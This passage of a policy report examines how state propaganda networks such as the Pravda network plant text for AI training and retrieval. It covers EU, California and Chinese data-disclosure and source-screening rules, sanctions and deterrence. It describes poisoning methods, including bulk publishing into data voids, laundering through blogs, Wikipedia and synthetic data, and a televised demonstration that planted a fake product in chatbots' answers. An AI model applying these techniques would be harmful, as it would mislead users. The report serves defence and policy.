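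The grades depend on weights the Lab chose and are not legal verdicts. The Lab treats optional fields as mandatory to reward developers who volunteer more, so a company that does only what the law requires loses marks. It ignores fields that don't apply, which helps developers with simple data. Bria AI, for example, scored well partly because it trained its model only on licensed data, for which developers have little to fill in on the form. The Lab also can't check the summaries against the actual training data.

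Still, the best grades went mostly to small, open projects, so cost probably doesn't explain the large companies' lower grades. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, points to copyright lawsuits, which give developers a reason to disclose as little as possible. If a company publishes a list of the sites it crawled, plaintiffs could use that list as evidence against it.

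The most important gap in the disclosures concerns crawled websites. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, published by AI Accountability Lab on 7 August 2026, reported that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, although the disclosure form explicitly asks for them. Most developers said they used Common Crawl without stating which version.

### Looking for the Pravda network in one summary

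OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 2 September, is a good test of whether a researcher can use such a summary to find out if a model was trained on articles from the Pravda network. Some of the model's training data is as recent as August 2026, by which time the network had published millions of articles.

In the field for large public datasets, OpenAI wrote only that the training data "includes text from Common Crawl". Common Crawl publishes dated archives, and OpenAI does not say which ones it used. The date matters because DFRLab found far more English-language Pravda pages in the archive from late 2025 than in the one from a year earlier.

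If OpenAI had named the Common Crawl archives it used, the researcher could search them for Pravda addresses. Brandizzi describes starting such a search in *The Digital Poisoners*, with a list of 306 domains and archives from 2013 to 2024. Because OpenAI's entry omits the dates, the researcher can't tell which archives to search, and so can't trace any Pravda material that may have reached OpenAI through Common Crawl. The disclosure form gives "snapshots of common crawl" as an example of a public dataset and asks for a link, so OpenAI's entry appears to fall short of the rules.

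OpenAI also collects pages with its own crawler, GPTBot. The researcher would next check the form's field for the most relevant domain names, which requires a list of addresses such as "example.com". OpenAI instead describes kinds of site, such as academic repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals". Such a portal could be a Pravda edition or a city's tourist website, so the researcher still could not tell whether OpenAI had collected Pravda pages.

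Google filled in the same field similarly. In its summary for Gemini 3 Pro, it refers to public websites in the "educational, government, legal, and research sectors" (Google, 2026), and it uses the same description for Gemma 4.

OpenAI says more about its filtering. It screened text for quality and safety, and used a US government list of piracy sites to help decide which domains to exclude. It does not mention a list of propaganda sites or of outlets under EU sanctions. It may not use one, or it may have seen no reason to volunteer the information, so readers can't tell from the disclosure how OpenAI treats RT.

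A useful disclosure could be short. Bergmanis and colleagues reported in one sentence that they had excluded the Pravda network from TildeOpen's training data.

### What a complete form would show

If OpenAI had listed its domains properly, the Pravda network would probably have been easy to find. For example, a large company's crawler might save 2 billion pages of similar length from 20 million domains, including 40,000 pages from news-pravda.com. At most 50,000 domains could have that many pages each, because 50,000 × 40,000 is 2 billion. The Pravda domain would therefore rank among the top 50,000, well within the top 2 million that the company has to list.

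A small company with the same data would list only 1,000 domains, and news-pravda.com could easily be left off. A new propaganda site with ten pages would probably be missing from both lists, though ten pages might be enough to fill a data void. A list of domains also can't reveal a planted article on an otherwise genuine site. Readers who saw Radio Prima on the list would not learn from it that the station's report about Zelensky was doubtful.

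The 10% rule is also ambiguous because the Commission did not make clear whether to rank text, images and video separately or together, or how to measure a site's size (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*). A company that ranked everything together by file size would fill its list with video sites and push sites that are mostly text further down.

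Pages from Common Crawl belong in the field for public datasets and don't count towards the list of domains, so a developer that took all its web text from Common Crawl would have no domains to list. Readers would have to search the archives themselves, and they still wouldn't know which pages got through the developer's filters. Likewise, OpenAI could answer fully for GPTBot and still leave out any Pravda pages it got through Common Crawl.

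The Commission recommends that developers answer requests about domains missing from the list, but the recommendation is voluntary and applies to protected works that rights holders have put online. The Russian state agency TASS, which owns its articles, would have a clearer claim to ask about its own website than a researcher worried about TASS.

### What regulators can demand in private

The Commission has much stronger powers than the public. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), Articles 91 to 93 of the Act allow the Commission's AI Office to demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and request corrections. The documents include the confidential description of data sources under Annex XI.

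The AI Office could ask a developer for much more specific information than the public form requires. It could send a list of known Pravda domains and ask how many tokens from each one remained after filtering, and how many times the model was trained on them. A developer that had kept the address of every page could answer with a simple search. If it hadn't, the regulator would learn that the developer couldn't trace its own data.

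It is uncertain whether the AI Office would ask such a question. In its notice on the form, the Commission says that the office will supervise the summaries without checking whether a developer used specific content. That limits the office more than the Act does. In Recital 108 of the Act, lawmakers ruled out a work-by-work assessment "in terms of copyright compliance", which leaves more room for questions about propaganda. The Commission could clear this up by amending its notice.

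So far the AI Office seems to have other priorities. Borak (2026), in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, expected the office to begin with safety and security. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *AI Round Up August 2026* (2026) reports that requests sent to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at the end of August concerned their internal security practices.

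Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. The AI Accountability Lab, citing Euractiv, says the AI Office is investigating the training summaries as well. Mätzler adds that the office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which might help because an employee may know about an undisclosed source that no outsider could detect.

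WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) advises companies to keep their technical documentation and public summary consistent. A regulator who holds both can look for contradictions, which gives companies some reason to prepare them carefully, but two consistent documents could still be wrong in the same way. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups and several researchers and politicians urge the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers declare. The letter's examples are computing power and test results, and training data would be a sensible addition.

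### California's law

California's Training Data Transparency Act (AB 2013) took effect on 1 January 2026. As Orr explains, it requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training datasets in twelve categories, including the types of data, how they acquired it, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and whether they used synthetic data.

The California law requires developers to describe how they cleaned or modified their datasets and why, so a company that had removed state media would have an obvious place to say so. The EU form has a field for measures against illegal content, but that field specifically excludes ordinary data selection. California does not require a list of crawled domains, however, so a company could comply fully without naming any website it had crawled.

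Early disclosures in California have also been vague. Orr notes that OpenAI's lists broad categories such as public internet sources, licensed datasets, and data from users and human labellers. OpenAI has published more in Europe, where it at least names Common Crawl and GPTBot.

xAI challenged the law in federal court. It argued that the disclosures would force it to reveal trade secrets, in violation of the Fifth Amendment's protection of property, and would compel it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. The court denied the challenge in March 2026, and xAI appealed. Orr described the appeal as still under way in late October.

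If xAI defeated a requirement for a high-level summary, a law that made companies name thousands of websites would be even harder to defend. The trade secrets argument is weaker for the names of public websites than for the proportions in a training mix, because site owners can often see in their server logs which crawlers have visited. But a crawler's visit doesn't prove that the company used the page.

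### Proposals to improve disclosure

In a resolution of March 2026, the European Parliament called for greater transparency about training on copyrighted work. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) says the Commission will monitor how developers use the form, revise it if necessary and explore additional mechanisms for rights holders. It also says the Commission will examine whether current law can limit the harm that retrieval does to news publishers. These plans mainly concern copyright, but revising the form would be a good opportunity to add the dates of Common Crawl archives and require separate lists of domains for text.

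*Recommendations* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) proposes a single official website for all the summaries, with more structured questions and links to earlier versions. Researchers would no longer have to search through help pages, where OpenAI put its summary, and could compare summaries more easily. If every developer submitted its domains as a machine-readable list, DFRLab could check them all against the Pravda network in an afternoon.

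Orr thinks that more detail about a dataset's contents would not be enough, because outsiders would still not know why a developer included a source. Martino Lena makes a related argument about safety tests, and proposes a public classification of the choices developers make. For propaganda, the reasons matter most when a site is missing from the data. A newspaper may be missing because it blocked the developer's crawler, a filter scored its text poorly, or someone judged it unreliable. Only in the last case would the newspaper have grounds to appeal against a judgement of its reliability.

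### Keeping records that others can check

All these disclosures depend on the developer's own records. Good records would have to begin when a crawler saves a page, since developers can't easily reconstruct the information after mixing and filtering billions of pages.

The simplest record is a dataset's version, which identifies the exact copy an auditor needs to examine. OpenAI's entry for Common Crawl does not include one.

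A file's hash changes when the file does, so hashes can stop a developer from secretly altering the evidence later. Before training, the developer would calculate a hash for every file in the dataset and give the list to a regulator. If the developer quietly removed 40,000 Pravda pages before an audit a year later, the data would no longer match the list. To prove that the developer trained the model on the listed files, the auditor would also need records of the training run.

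Signed records show who handled the data. The crawler's operator could record each page's address, the time of collection and a hash of the text, then sign the record digitally. A company that filtered the page would add its own signed entry. RAND's guide to data provenance includes the CycloneDX Machine Learning Bill of Materials, a standard way to list the components of an AI system.

Content credentials start one step earlier, with the publisher. They are signed statements, attached to a photograph, video or other file, that record who made it and how it was edited. A newspaper could use them to expose forgeries of its work. They are less useful for web text, because most pages have none and copying and pasting an article leaves them behind. A propagandist can also sign articles, since a signature identifies whoever holds the key but doesn't show whether that person is honest.

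Unlike OpenAI's summary, these records together could show an investigator whether pages from news-pravda.com were in the training data, when the crawler saved them and which filters they got through. If analysts exposed a new network, developers could also find and remove its pages before training the next model.

### Why a perfect record can still hide the origin

Suppose TASS publishes an article on Monday. A Telegram channel copies it, and on Tuesday a Pravda site publishes a German translation. On Wednesday a small German blog rewrites the translation without naming a source, and on Thursday a crawler saves the blog's page. The signed record would accurately give the blog's address, the exact time and the hash, but it would not mention TASS, because the record started after the information laundering had finished.

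Hashes wouldn't connect the blog to TASS either, because a translation has a different hash from the original. Even an untranslated copy would have a different hash if the blog had changed only the headline.

Wikipedia is a harder case, because its editors usually act in good faith. DFRLab found links to 162 Pravda sites on Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. When an editor summarises a Pravda article, a correct record of the training data will list Wikipedia as the source of that summary. Developers often give Wikipedia extra weight, so the claim could gain influence as well as respectability. The footnote link might let someone trace the claim to Pravda, but developers may remove footnotes when they extract the text.

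Synthetic data can hide origins in a similar way. OpenAI reports that it generated some of GPT-6 Astra's training text with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. If one of those models had learned a slanted account of the war in Ukraine, it could have repeated it in its synthetic text, and the record would list the model as the source. To address this, the EU form includes a request for links to the older models' summaries, but OpenAI's entry contains none. The risk is probably small for coding or mathematics exercises and larger for text about politics or history.

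An investigator has to compare laundered text with other texts to find where it began. Waight and colleagues did this with Chinese state news. A developer could do the same for Russian propaganda, using software that compares meaning across languages and looks for the earliest version. The developer would need to keep a collection of TASS and RT articles for comparison, even if it excluded them all from training.

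## Can those who plant the text be stopped or punished?

Comparing texts can trace a blog's article to TASS but can't identify who arranged the copying. To punish that person, a government needs a name, a law that covers what they did and some way to reach them. TigerWeb, the company behind the Pravda sites, is in Russian-occupied Crimea, where European police cannot make arrests. Governments have therefore mostly pressured the businesses that such operators depend on, or tried to keep readers away from the operators' sites.

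### Attribution

The EEAS attributed 29% of the 540 incidents it recorded in 2025 to Russia and 6% to China. It did not attribute the other 65%, about 350 incidents, but said they showed signs of coordination with sites and accounts that analysts had already linked to Russia or China.

These percentages come from a selective sample. The EEAS does not monitor every region or language, and 88% of the posts, videos and other items it collected came from X, partly because X's data is easier to get. A network that publishes mainly for web crawlers could easily be under-represented.

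Company records provide some of the best evidence. Investigators gave the name Falsos Amigos to a group of about twelve seemingly independent news websites that shared a domain, videostory.com. A Chinese state-owned company set up by the state broadcasters CCTV and CGTN had registered the domain. The sites also published reworded CGTN articles at almost the same time as the originals.

Analysts also look for repeated methods. In Operation Overload, a campaign that favours Russian interests, one set of fake accounts posts a video and a second set reshares it. This pattern helps analysts link incidents, but it is weaker evidence of who is paying. The EEAS found a single network of fake accounts on X boosting both Overload and Spamouflage, a campaign aligned with China. It thinks the network was for hire, so two operations that share accounts may share only a contractor. VIGINUM had the same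 difficulty with TigerWeb, since it could name the web developer but not the client.

### Why bulk publishing is usually legal

Most democracies let anyone run a website without a licence and set no limit on how many articles it publishes, even if that is 10,000 a day. False statements are generally lawful unless they defame or defraud somebody or break a specific rule, for example on elections. Translating articles from an outlet such as TASS without permission can infringe copyright, but TASS would have to complain, and it has little reason to because the translations distribute its work for free.

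Police can act when an operation also involves an ordinary crime. The EEAS lists money laundering, hacking, forged documents, fraudulently registered domains and impersonation among the possible grounds. Doppelgänger, which copies the appearance of newspapers such as *Der Spiegel*, is fairly exposed to such charges. The Pravda network is much less exposed, because it runs sites under its own brand and fills them with text that anyone can read elsewhere. It is most legally vulnerable for republishing content from outlets the EU has banned.

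### Sanctions on the operators

The EU can impose sanctions without proving a crime. Its member governments decide unanimously, using intelligence and other evidence, and the person or company can then challenge the decision in court. In 2025 the EU listed TigerWeb and its founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko, under a framework it had created in October 2024 for Russia's "destabilising activities". In April 2026 it added Euromore, a pro-Kremlin media platform, and Pravfond, a foundation financed by the Russian state. The EEAS's *Russian hybrid threats* puts the total under this framework at 69 people and 19 entities. The EU freezes any assets that those listed hold in the EU and forbids its citizens and companies to give them money or other economic resources.

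The sanctions did not stop the Pravda network. In April 2026, DFRLab found its sites still publishing in high volume and accessible in the EU. The EEAS estimates that the network published about 10,000 articles a day in 2025, about the same rate the American Sunlight Project calculated at the start of that year. Nobody has published a count comparing the months before and after the sanctions, so they may have slowed the network slightly.

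A web developer in Crimea probably has few European assets to freeze. Ukraine, whose reputation the network constantly attacks, had not sanctioned TigerWeb or Shevchenko by April 2026.

The case of Doppelgänger is slightly more encouraging. The EU has sanctioned the two Russian companies that run it, the Social Design Agency and Struktura. The EEAS found that in 2025 the operation's activity was stable or slightly lower, that it set up fewer web addresses imitating newspapers, and that it seemed to have given up its usual methods on Meta's platforms. It also started publishing for Hebrew speakers. The sanctions may have contributed to the decline, but so may the platforms' removal of its accounts.

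Britain has its own sanctions list, to which it added the Social Design Agency in October 2024 and Rybar, the Russian network whose ChatGPT accounts OpenAI later blocked, in December 2025. The UK government updated *UK action against Russian foreign information warfare* (2025) with further measures in May 2026. As with the EU's list, no one has publicly measured how much less the targets published afterwards.

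Sanctions can still be useful because of how they affect companies other than the target. They give AI developers a public, documented reason to exclude a site without relying on anyone's opinion of its accuracy. They may also oblige European hosting companies to drop a customer. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), a guide to the sanctions on Russian media, treats hosting and internet services as resources that companies may not provide to outlets on an older asset-freeze list. If the same reading applies to TigerWeb, a European company that hosted the Pravda sites would be breaking the law.

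### Broadcasting bans

The EU's other main instrument is its ban on RT and other named Russian outlets. The ban applies no matter who distributes the material, so it should cover an RT article on a Pravda site. But it includes only three of the Pravda network's five largest sources (RT, RIA Novosti and Lenta). The EU has sanctioned the director general of TASS but not TASS itself, so a site that reposts a TASS article is not distributing banned content, even if the article is identical to one from RIA Novosti.

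Mirror sites and reposted articles get around the ban much as they get around developers' blocklists. The Commission's guide extends the ban to new domains that a banned outlet controls or that anyone uses to get around the rules, but internet providers still have to learn that those domains exist. The guide links to partial lists kept by bodies in Lithuania, Austria, Estonia and Denmark, but gives no complete EU list.

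The EU adopts the ban, but national authorities manage the blocking, and DFRLab warns that some may not follow through. A provider in one country may block an address that still works across the border. In April 2026, DFRLab could not find RT's or Sputnik's websites through Google from inside the EU, but it could still open some of them with a direct link. UNITED24 Media's *Despite EU Sanctions, Kremlin Propaganda Remains Online Across Europe, Investigation Finds* reports that most of the sanctioned outlets' sites were still accessible when ISD checked them.

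Social media companies have had similar trouble. *Sanctioned but Thriving* (2024), by the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback, draws on five reports from the summer of 2024 about sanctioned people and outlets on online platforms. On Facebook alone, Science Feedback found ten personal accounts of sanctioned media figures, one with 150,000 followers.

The ban has probably still reduced the audience, because people are less likely to visit a mirror site if they have to know its address than if they see it at the top of a search page. In the last quarter of 2025, according to Espreso, Germans made up 2.27% of RT's readers and Spaniards 1.48%. The German Marshall Fund concludes that a complete ban is impossible and recommends staying vigilant. That may be enough for human readers, but a chatbot can open an obscure mirror as easily as a famous newspaper and show its contents to someone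 who would never have looked for it.

### The FIMI Deterrence Playbook

In March 2026 the EEAS published a plan for using all these instruments together. Its FIMI Deterrence Playbook borrows the military idea of a "kill chain", which divides an attack into steps so that defenders can interrupt it early. The aim is to make manipulation cost more than it is worth. The plan has three stages, and the last column below applies each one to the Pravda network:

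| Stage | What the operator does | How governments and companies can respond | The Pravda network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Raises money and hires contractors | Sanctions; prosecution for crimes such as illegal financing | The EU has listed TigerWeb, but its client is unknown |
| Digital infrastructure | Registers domains, rents servers and opens accounts | Refuse hosting; suspend domains; block payments and advertising income | About 100 of its sites share one domain |
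| Content | Publishes material and spreads it | Remove illegal material; limit artificial amplification; expose the operation | Little of the material is clearly illegal, and exposure in 2024 did not stop it |

The second stage looks the most promising for this network. The EEAS counted 101 of its sites under a single main domain, so suspending that domain's registration could take them all offline. However, the domain ends in .com, and Verisign, which runs the .com registry, is an American company. European officials would need the cooperation of Verisign or the registrar that sold the domain, and might need an American court order.

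Targeting payment channels is less promising. The EEAS suggests cutting off advertising income and donations, which would hurt an operation that depended on them. But a network with hardly any readers can't be earning much from adverts, so someone else presumably funds it.

The EU's Digital Services Act helps mainly at the third stage, and only through the platforms. It does not apply to the operators or their sponsors unless they run a regulated service. It is also designed to address fake accounts and artificial amplification, but a Pravda article can reach a chatbot without either.

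The EEAS gives examples of successful action at each stage. In 2025, European police arrested seven people and dismantled a business behind 49 million fake accounts. Another police operation targeted the servers of NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group that floods websites with traffic to knock them offline. TikTok disrupted more than 13,000 inauthentic accounts around the Moldovan elections. The EEAS does not estimate how much manipulation these actions prevented, and none of them involved text planted for AI systems.

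Its own figures suggest that the operators are coping with countermeasures. The Pravda network increased its output in 2025, and Storm-1516, which the EEAS treats as the same operation as CopyCop, nearly doubled its own. The Playbook is too new to have prevented this, but several of its tools had been in use for years. ISD has also found campaigns that responded to restrictions by moving to proxy websites, bot networks and local influencers.

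Success is also hard to judge. The EEAS considers most of these operations weak because few real people like, share or comment on their posts. That is a sensible measure of influence on human readers, but a chatbot can still draw its answer from a page that nobody reads. Testing whether the Playbook works against poisoning would require knowing how often chatbots retrieve an operation's pages before and after officials act. Only the AI companies and search providers have complete records of these retrievals.

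### Criminal and foreign-interference law

Prosecutors have had most success against people and property within their reach. In September 2024 the US Justice Department used laws against money laundering and trademark counterfeiting to seize 32 domains that Doppelgänger was using, some of which imitated American and European newspapers. The same day, it charged two RT employees with secretly channelling nearly $10 million to an American company that produced political videos. The domains went offline, but the two employees remained at large.

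The seizure shows what a registrar or registry can do under a court order. A similar seizure would be harder against the Pravda network because it doesn't imitate newspapers, so prosecutors would need evidence of some other offence, such as a breach of American sanctions.

The German case about RT videos on a donation-funded website is a criminal prosecution based on the EU's broadcasting ban. Prosecutors in Saarbrücken accuse the three defendants of posting videos on four occasions in 2023, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber)* (2026). Two of them had received about €60,000 in donations in sixteen months. German law punishes breaches of such a ban with three months to five years in prison, and with at least one year for those acting professionally. The German court has not yet decided the case.

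It is uncomfortable that three people who reposted a handful of videos could go to prison while the company that republishes the same outlet every day in dozens of languages is out of reach. The EU's highest court refused to exempt small reposters because a propagandist could otherwise split a large campaign into many tiny ones. But prosecutors can still use some judgement about which cases are worth pursuing.

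Britain's National Security Act 2023 comes closer to covering this conduct. Its offence of foreign interference, which carries a maximum sentence of 14 years, can apply to someone who misrepresents their identity or purpose for a foreign power in order to affect British politics. Running a website that hides its government sponsor might qualify. Prosecutors would have to prove the link to the foreign power, which again raises the problem of attribution, and the authorities would still have to arrest the operator.

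### Does a chatbot that cites RT break the sanctions?

If the operators are out of reach, the obvious alternative is to act against the companies that pass on their text. Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that, in tests by Reporters Without Borders, some chatbots summarised banned outlets' articles even after opening pages that stated the outlets were under sanctions. Whether this is illegal depends on a legal provision written for television and websites.

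Article 2f of Regulation 833/2014 forbids operators to broadcast the listed outlets' content, or to "enable, facilitate or otherwise contribute to" its broadcast. It mentions cable, satellite, internet providers, video platforms and applications only as examples.

There is a good argument that this ban covers chatbots. The EU's highest court defines an operator so broadly that the term seems to include OpenAI. The Commission interprets "broadcast" as distributing any type of content by any means, including short news items online, and names search engines among the services that must comply. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that OpenAI has treated ChatGPT as subject to the EU's rules for search engines in its transparency reports since 2024. It would be odd if Google had to remove a link to RT from its results while ChatGPT could display the same link with a summary of the article.

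The companies can reasonably reply that the ban concerns content "by" the listed outlets, while a summary is new text that a model wrote. Copyright law similarly distinguishes a newspaper's wording from the facts it reports. The companies can also point out that the Commission lets journalists use extracts from banned outlets to inform their audience objectively, provided they aren't trying to evade the sanctions. A chatbot that explains RT's claims and says who owns RT may be doing much the same thing.

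A company might also say that it didn't know it was breaking the rules. Under Article 10 of the regulation, people are not liable if they neither knew nor had reasonable cause to suspect that they were. This defence is weak when the user has asked for RT by name, but much stronger when the chatbot cites an obscure Azerbaijani site that has copied an RT article, as ChatGPT did in ISD's test.

The answer probably differs from case to case. A court could disagree with any of these judgements:

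| What the chatbot does | Likely position under the ban |
|---|---|
| Reproduces long passages of an RT article and links to the site | Probably a breach |
| Summarises an RT article on request, in its own words | Uncertain |
| Quotes a sentence, identifies RT as a sanctioned state outlet and gives other sources | Probably allowed, by analogy with journalism |
| Cites an RT article that an unlisted site has copied | Covered in principle, but the company may have had no reason to suspect it |
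| Repeats a claim that the model learned from RT in training, without a link | Probably outside the ban |

The Commission has not settled how sanctions apply to chatbots' answers, which Maristany de las Casas asked it to clarify in October 2025. It revised its guide on 17 July 2026 to reflect the court's definition of an operator, but the guide still does not mention chatbots or AI. The answer that names search engines dates from March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Even new guidance would not be final, because the court has ruled that the guide is not legally binding.

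There has been no ruling on the sanctions, but The Insider reports that Reporters Without Borders already wants the EU to investigate whether OpenAI is failing to prevent systemic disinformation risks, and to open infringement proceedings against the other companies. OpenAI replied that it took the findings seriously and would look at them more closely. The Digital Services Act is a better route than sanctions for most of the problem, because regulators can use it to address a pattern of answers without deciding whether a particular summary counts as a broadcast.

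The Commission could still remove much of the doubt by publishing a page of examples. It could tell companies not to reproduce banned articles or link to them on request, but allow short, attributed quotations. That would protect a student who wants to know how Russian television explained the invasion and give developers a rule they could program.

### Sharing information between companies and governments

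In April 2026 an EU official, Chiara Zannini, said that AI developers should cooperate to identify attempts to groom their models (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Cooperate to detect 'LLM grooming,' EU official tells AI companies*). This makes sense because each company sees only part of an operation. One may notice that its crawler is collecting thousands of near-identical pages from new domains, and another that its chatbot has begun to cite those domains in answers about Armenia. If they shared this information, each could block the sites before they appeared in more answers.

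The companies now mainly publish what they learn about their own users. In one report, OpenAI describes banning ChatGPT accounts from Russia that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed group of experts in Israel. The institute's website contained copied academic work and a "sovereignty" index favorable to Russia. The report is useful, but it concerns people who used a chatbot to write propaganda. OpenAI could also disclose whether its search tool had ever retrieved the institute's website, the kind of page a model might treat as authoritative.

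Some of the necessary people and channels already exist. The largest American developers exchange information on threats through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which focuses on dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic has a threat intelligence team that looks for foreign influence operations, a source familiar with the company told Nilsson-Julien.

Maristany de las Casas proposes that AI companies build a shared, regularly updated repository of state-attributed sources, including known covert operations. The EEAS already records its incidents in STIX, a standard format for exchanging data about cyber threats, so companies could import them directly. Each entry should include the evidence and the date, because a bare list would spread one company's mistake to all the others.

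Competition law may make it risky for rival AI companies to agree to block the same websites. The US Federal Trade Commission has already accused advertising firms of colluding against publishers, and the AI companies might face a similar accusation. The risk would be lower if they shared technical evidence and each company decided for itself what to do with it.

American policy has also made cooperation with governments harder. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had warned technology companies about foreign operations. The department also limited criminal charges under the foreign agents law to conduct that resembles traditional espionage. The State Department closed its own office on foreign manipulation, then ended agreements with European governments to counter it together. In January 2026 the United States announced that it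 was leaving the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats in Helsinki.

The loss matters because most leading chatbots and the .com registry are American. US intelligence agencies have also supplied attributions that Europeans could not easily make themselves, such as that of Inforos, the group of sites that VIGINUM compared with the Pravda network. European agencies can still investigate networks and publish their findings, as VIGINUM did in 2024, but they can't order an American registry to suspend a domain. American companies may also hesitate to work closely with them if the US government regards such work as censorship.

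### Can deterrence work when text is almost free?

The Playbook assumes that an operator will stop when the costs exceed the benefits. Some invented figures show why it is difficult to raise costs that far here. If machine translation costs a tenth of a cent per article, translating 10,000 articles a day costs $3,650 a year. If the authorities also shut down the network's domain every month, and each move to a new one costs $200, that adds $2,400, for a total of $6,050. Even ten times as much would be trivial for a government that, according to the EEAS, plans to spend the equivalent of €1.56 billion on state-controlled media in 2026.

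When an operator loses a domain, links to it from Wikipedia and other sites stop working, and the new address has no record that would help it rank in searches. This would hurt the network most on subjects that other outlets also cover. In a data void, a new site may have no serious competitors, so the network could soon reappear in chatbots' answers. Shutting down a site also doesn't remove the copies that Common Crawl and other crawlers have already saved.

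Developers can instead reduce what operators gain from planting text. If a chatbot treats thirty copies of an article as one report, the extra twenty-nine achieve nothing. If a developer excludes a domain from training and retrieval, the operator gains nothing by publishing another million pages there. These measures don't depend on knowing who paid for the site, so they can also work in the 65% of incidents that the EEAS could not attribute. An operator can still open new domains or get an article onto a genuine site, but that takes more effort than publishing more of the same text.

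Governments will therefore have to rely mainly on duties on developers to counter planted text. They can make those duties easier to meet by investigating the networks and publishing the domains they find, since a developer can't exclude a site that nobody has identified. They should judge this work by how quickly the sites disappear from chatbots' answers, and not expect the operators to give up.

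Punishment is more likely to deter people who have something to lose in Europe or America. Storm-1516 increasingly pays influencers to spread its stories, and some of them may live where prosecutors can reach them. Carl Miller of Demos warns that firms helping brands to appear in chatbots' answers are developing skills that a hostile state could use. These firms have bank accounts, staff and reputations, so requiring them to check who their political clients are could affect them more than sanctions have affected TigerWeb.

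## Can the rules reach developers under state influence?

Duties on developers can work against the Pravda network because OpenAI and Mistral gain nothing by repeating its claims. In China, by contrast, the government defines which sources are unacceptable, can check whether a developer has removed them, and can suspend the developer's service if it hasn't. Requiring developers there to evaluate their sources would change little, because Chinese rules already require this for the government's own purposes.

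### China's source-screening rules

China's basic rules on generative AI are in the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 7 requires companies to increase the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data. Article 4 requires them to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and prohibits content that incites people to overturn the socialist system or harms the nation's image. Companies whose services could sway public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities.

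The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, sets the numerical limits. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Alibaba, Baidu and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft it. Before collecting data from any source, a developer must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer may not use that source. After collection, the developer samples again, applies the same limit and filters whatever remains. Assessors then check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable.

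A single domain can count as a source, so the rule can exclude a whole newspaper. Suppose a foreign paper has 10,000 articles online. If 600 of them (6%) fall into a prohibited category, developers cannot use any of the paper's articles, even those on unrelated subjects such as football. If only 400 do, the paper passes and developers only have to filter out those 400. The standard does not set a sample size for this check, so a paper near the limit could pass or fail by chance.

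The standard lists 29 kinds of illegal and unhealthy content. Many, such as promoting terrorism, defaming people or infringing copyright, would be unremarkable in other countries' rules. Others are meant to protect the state, including "undermining national unity" and "harming the national image". The list also covers false and harmful information, but it makes no exception for true statements that damage China's image. An accurate report on detentions in Xinjiang could therefore count against a newspaper, and a scripted article praising the Party would probably pass.

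The standard also requires at least 90% of the answers that assessors sample to be free of the listed risks. A company must also keep at least 500 test questions that the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so it can't comply by making its chatbot refuse everything political.

The catalogue entry *GB/T 45654-2025* lists the standard as "recommended", but in practice it is hard to avoid because it supports the filing process. It builds on a 2024 document, reproduced in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which required companies to assess themselves against its requirements and submit the report when they filed. The filing process is in regular use. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025), a law firm's update for November and December 2025, reports 73 newly filed services. Still, CSET,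 the Georgetown University research centre that translated the Standardization Administration of China's text, thinks it unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

A companion standard requires developers to attach source information, such as a web address or dataset name, to every sample of training data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards*. CSET notes that a draft of the standard defined safety to include both preventing disinformation and censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

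| Duty | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating sources | Developers sample every source and apply a 5% limit | Developers describe how they detect unsuitable sources, with no minimum standard |
| Recording origins | Developers label every data sample | Developers publish a general summary |
| Guarding against tampering | Developers of public services regularly check models for backdoors | Developers of high-risk systems must act against data poisoning, from December 2027 |
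| Telling others | Officials can demand the sources and must keep them confidential | The public sees the summary, and the AI Office can demand more |

On paper, China's rules for screening and tracing sources are much stricter than Europe's. But screening is only as good as its definition of a bad source, and nobody outside the government can use the Chinese records to challenge that definition.

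### China's campaign against commercial poisoning

Chinese officials also worry about outsiders who plant text. On 15 March 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV devoted part of its annual consumer rights programme to generative engine optimisation (GEO), the business of getting products into chatbots' answers. Lv reports in *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks* that some GEO firms mass-produced false information to influence AI models. In the programme's demonstration, an industry insider made up a fitness wristband with impossible features and used software to write more than ten articles about it. Within days two AI models ranked it highly, according to Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026). These few articles were enough because the product was a data void, with no other information about it online.

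China Daily reports that ByteDance said such systems did not affect its chatbot Doubao. Alibaba said they did not affect the "core reasoning capability" of its Qwen model. Alibaba's statement may be true, but it does not address retrieval poisoning, which changes an answer without changing the model.

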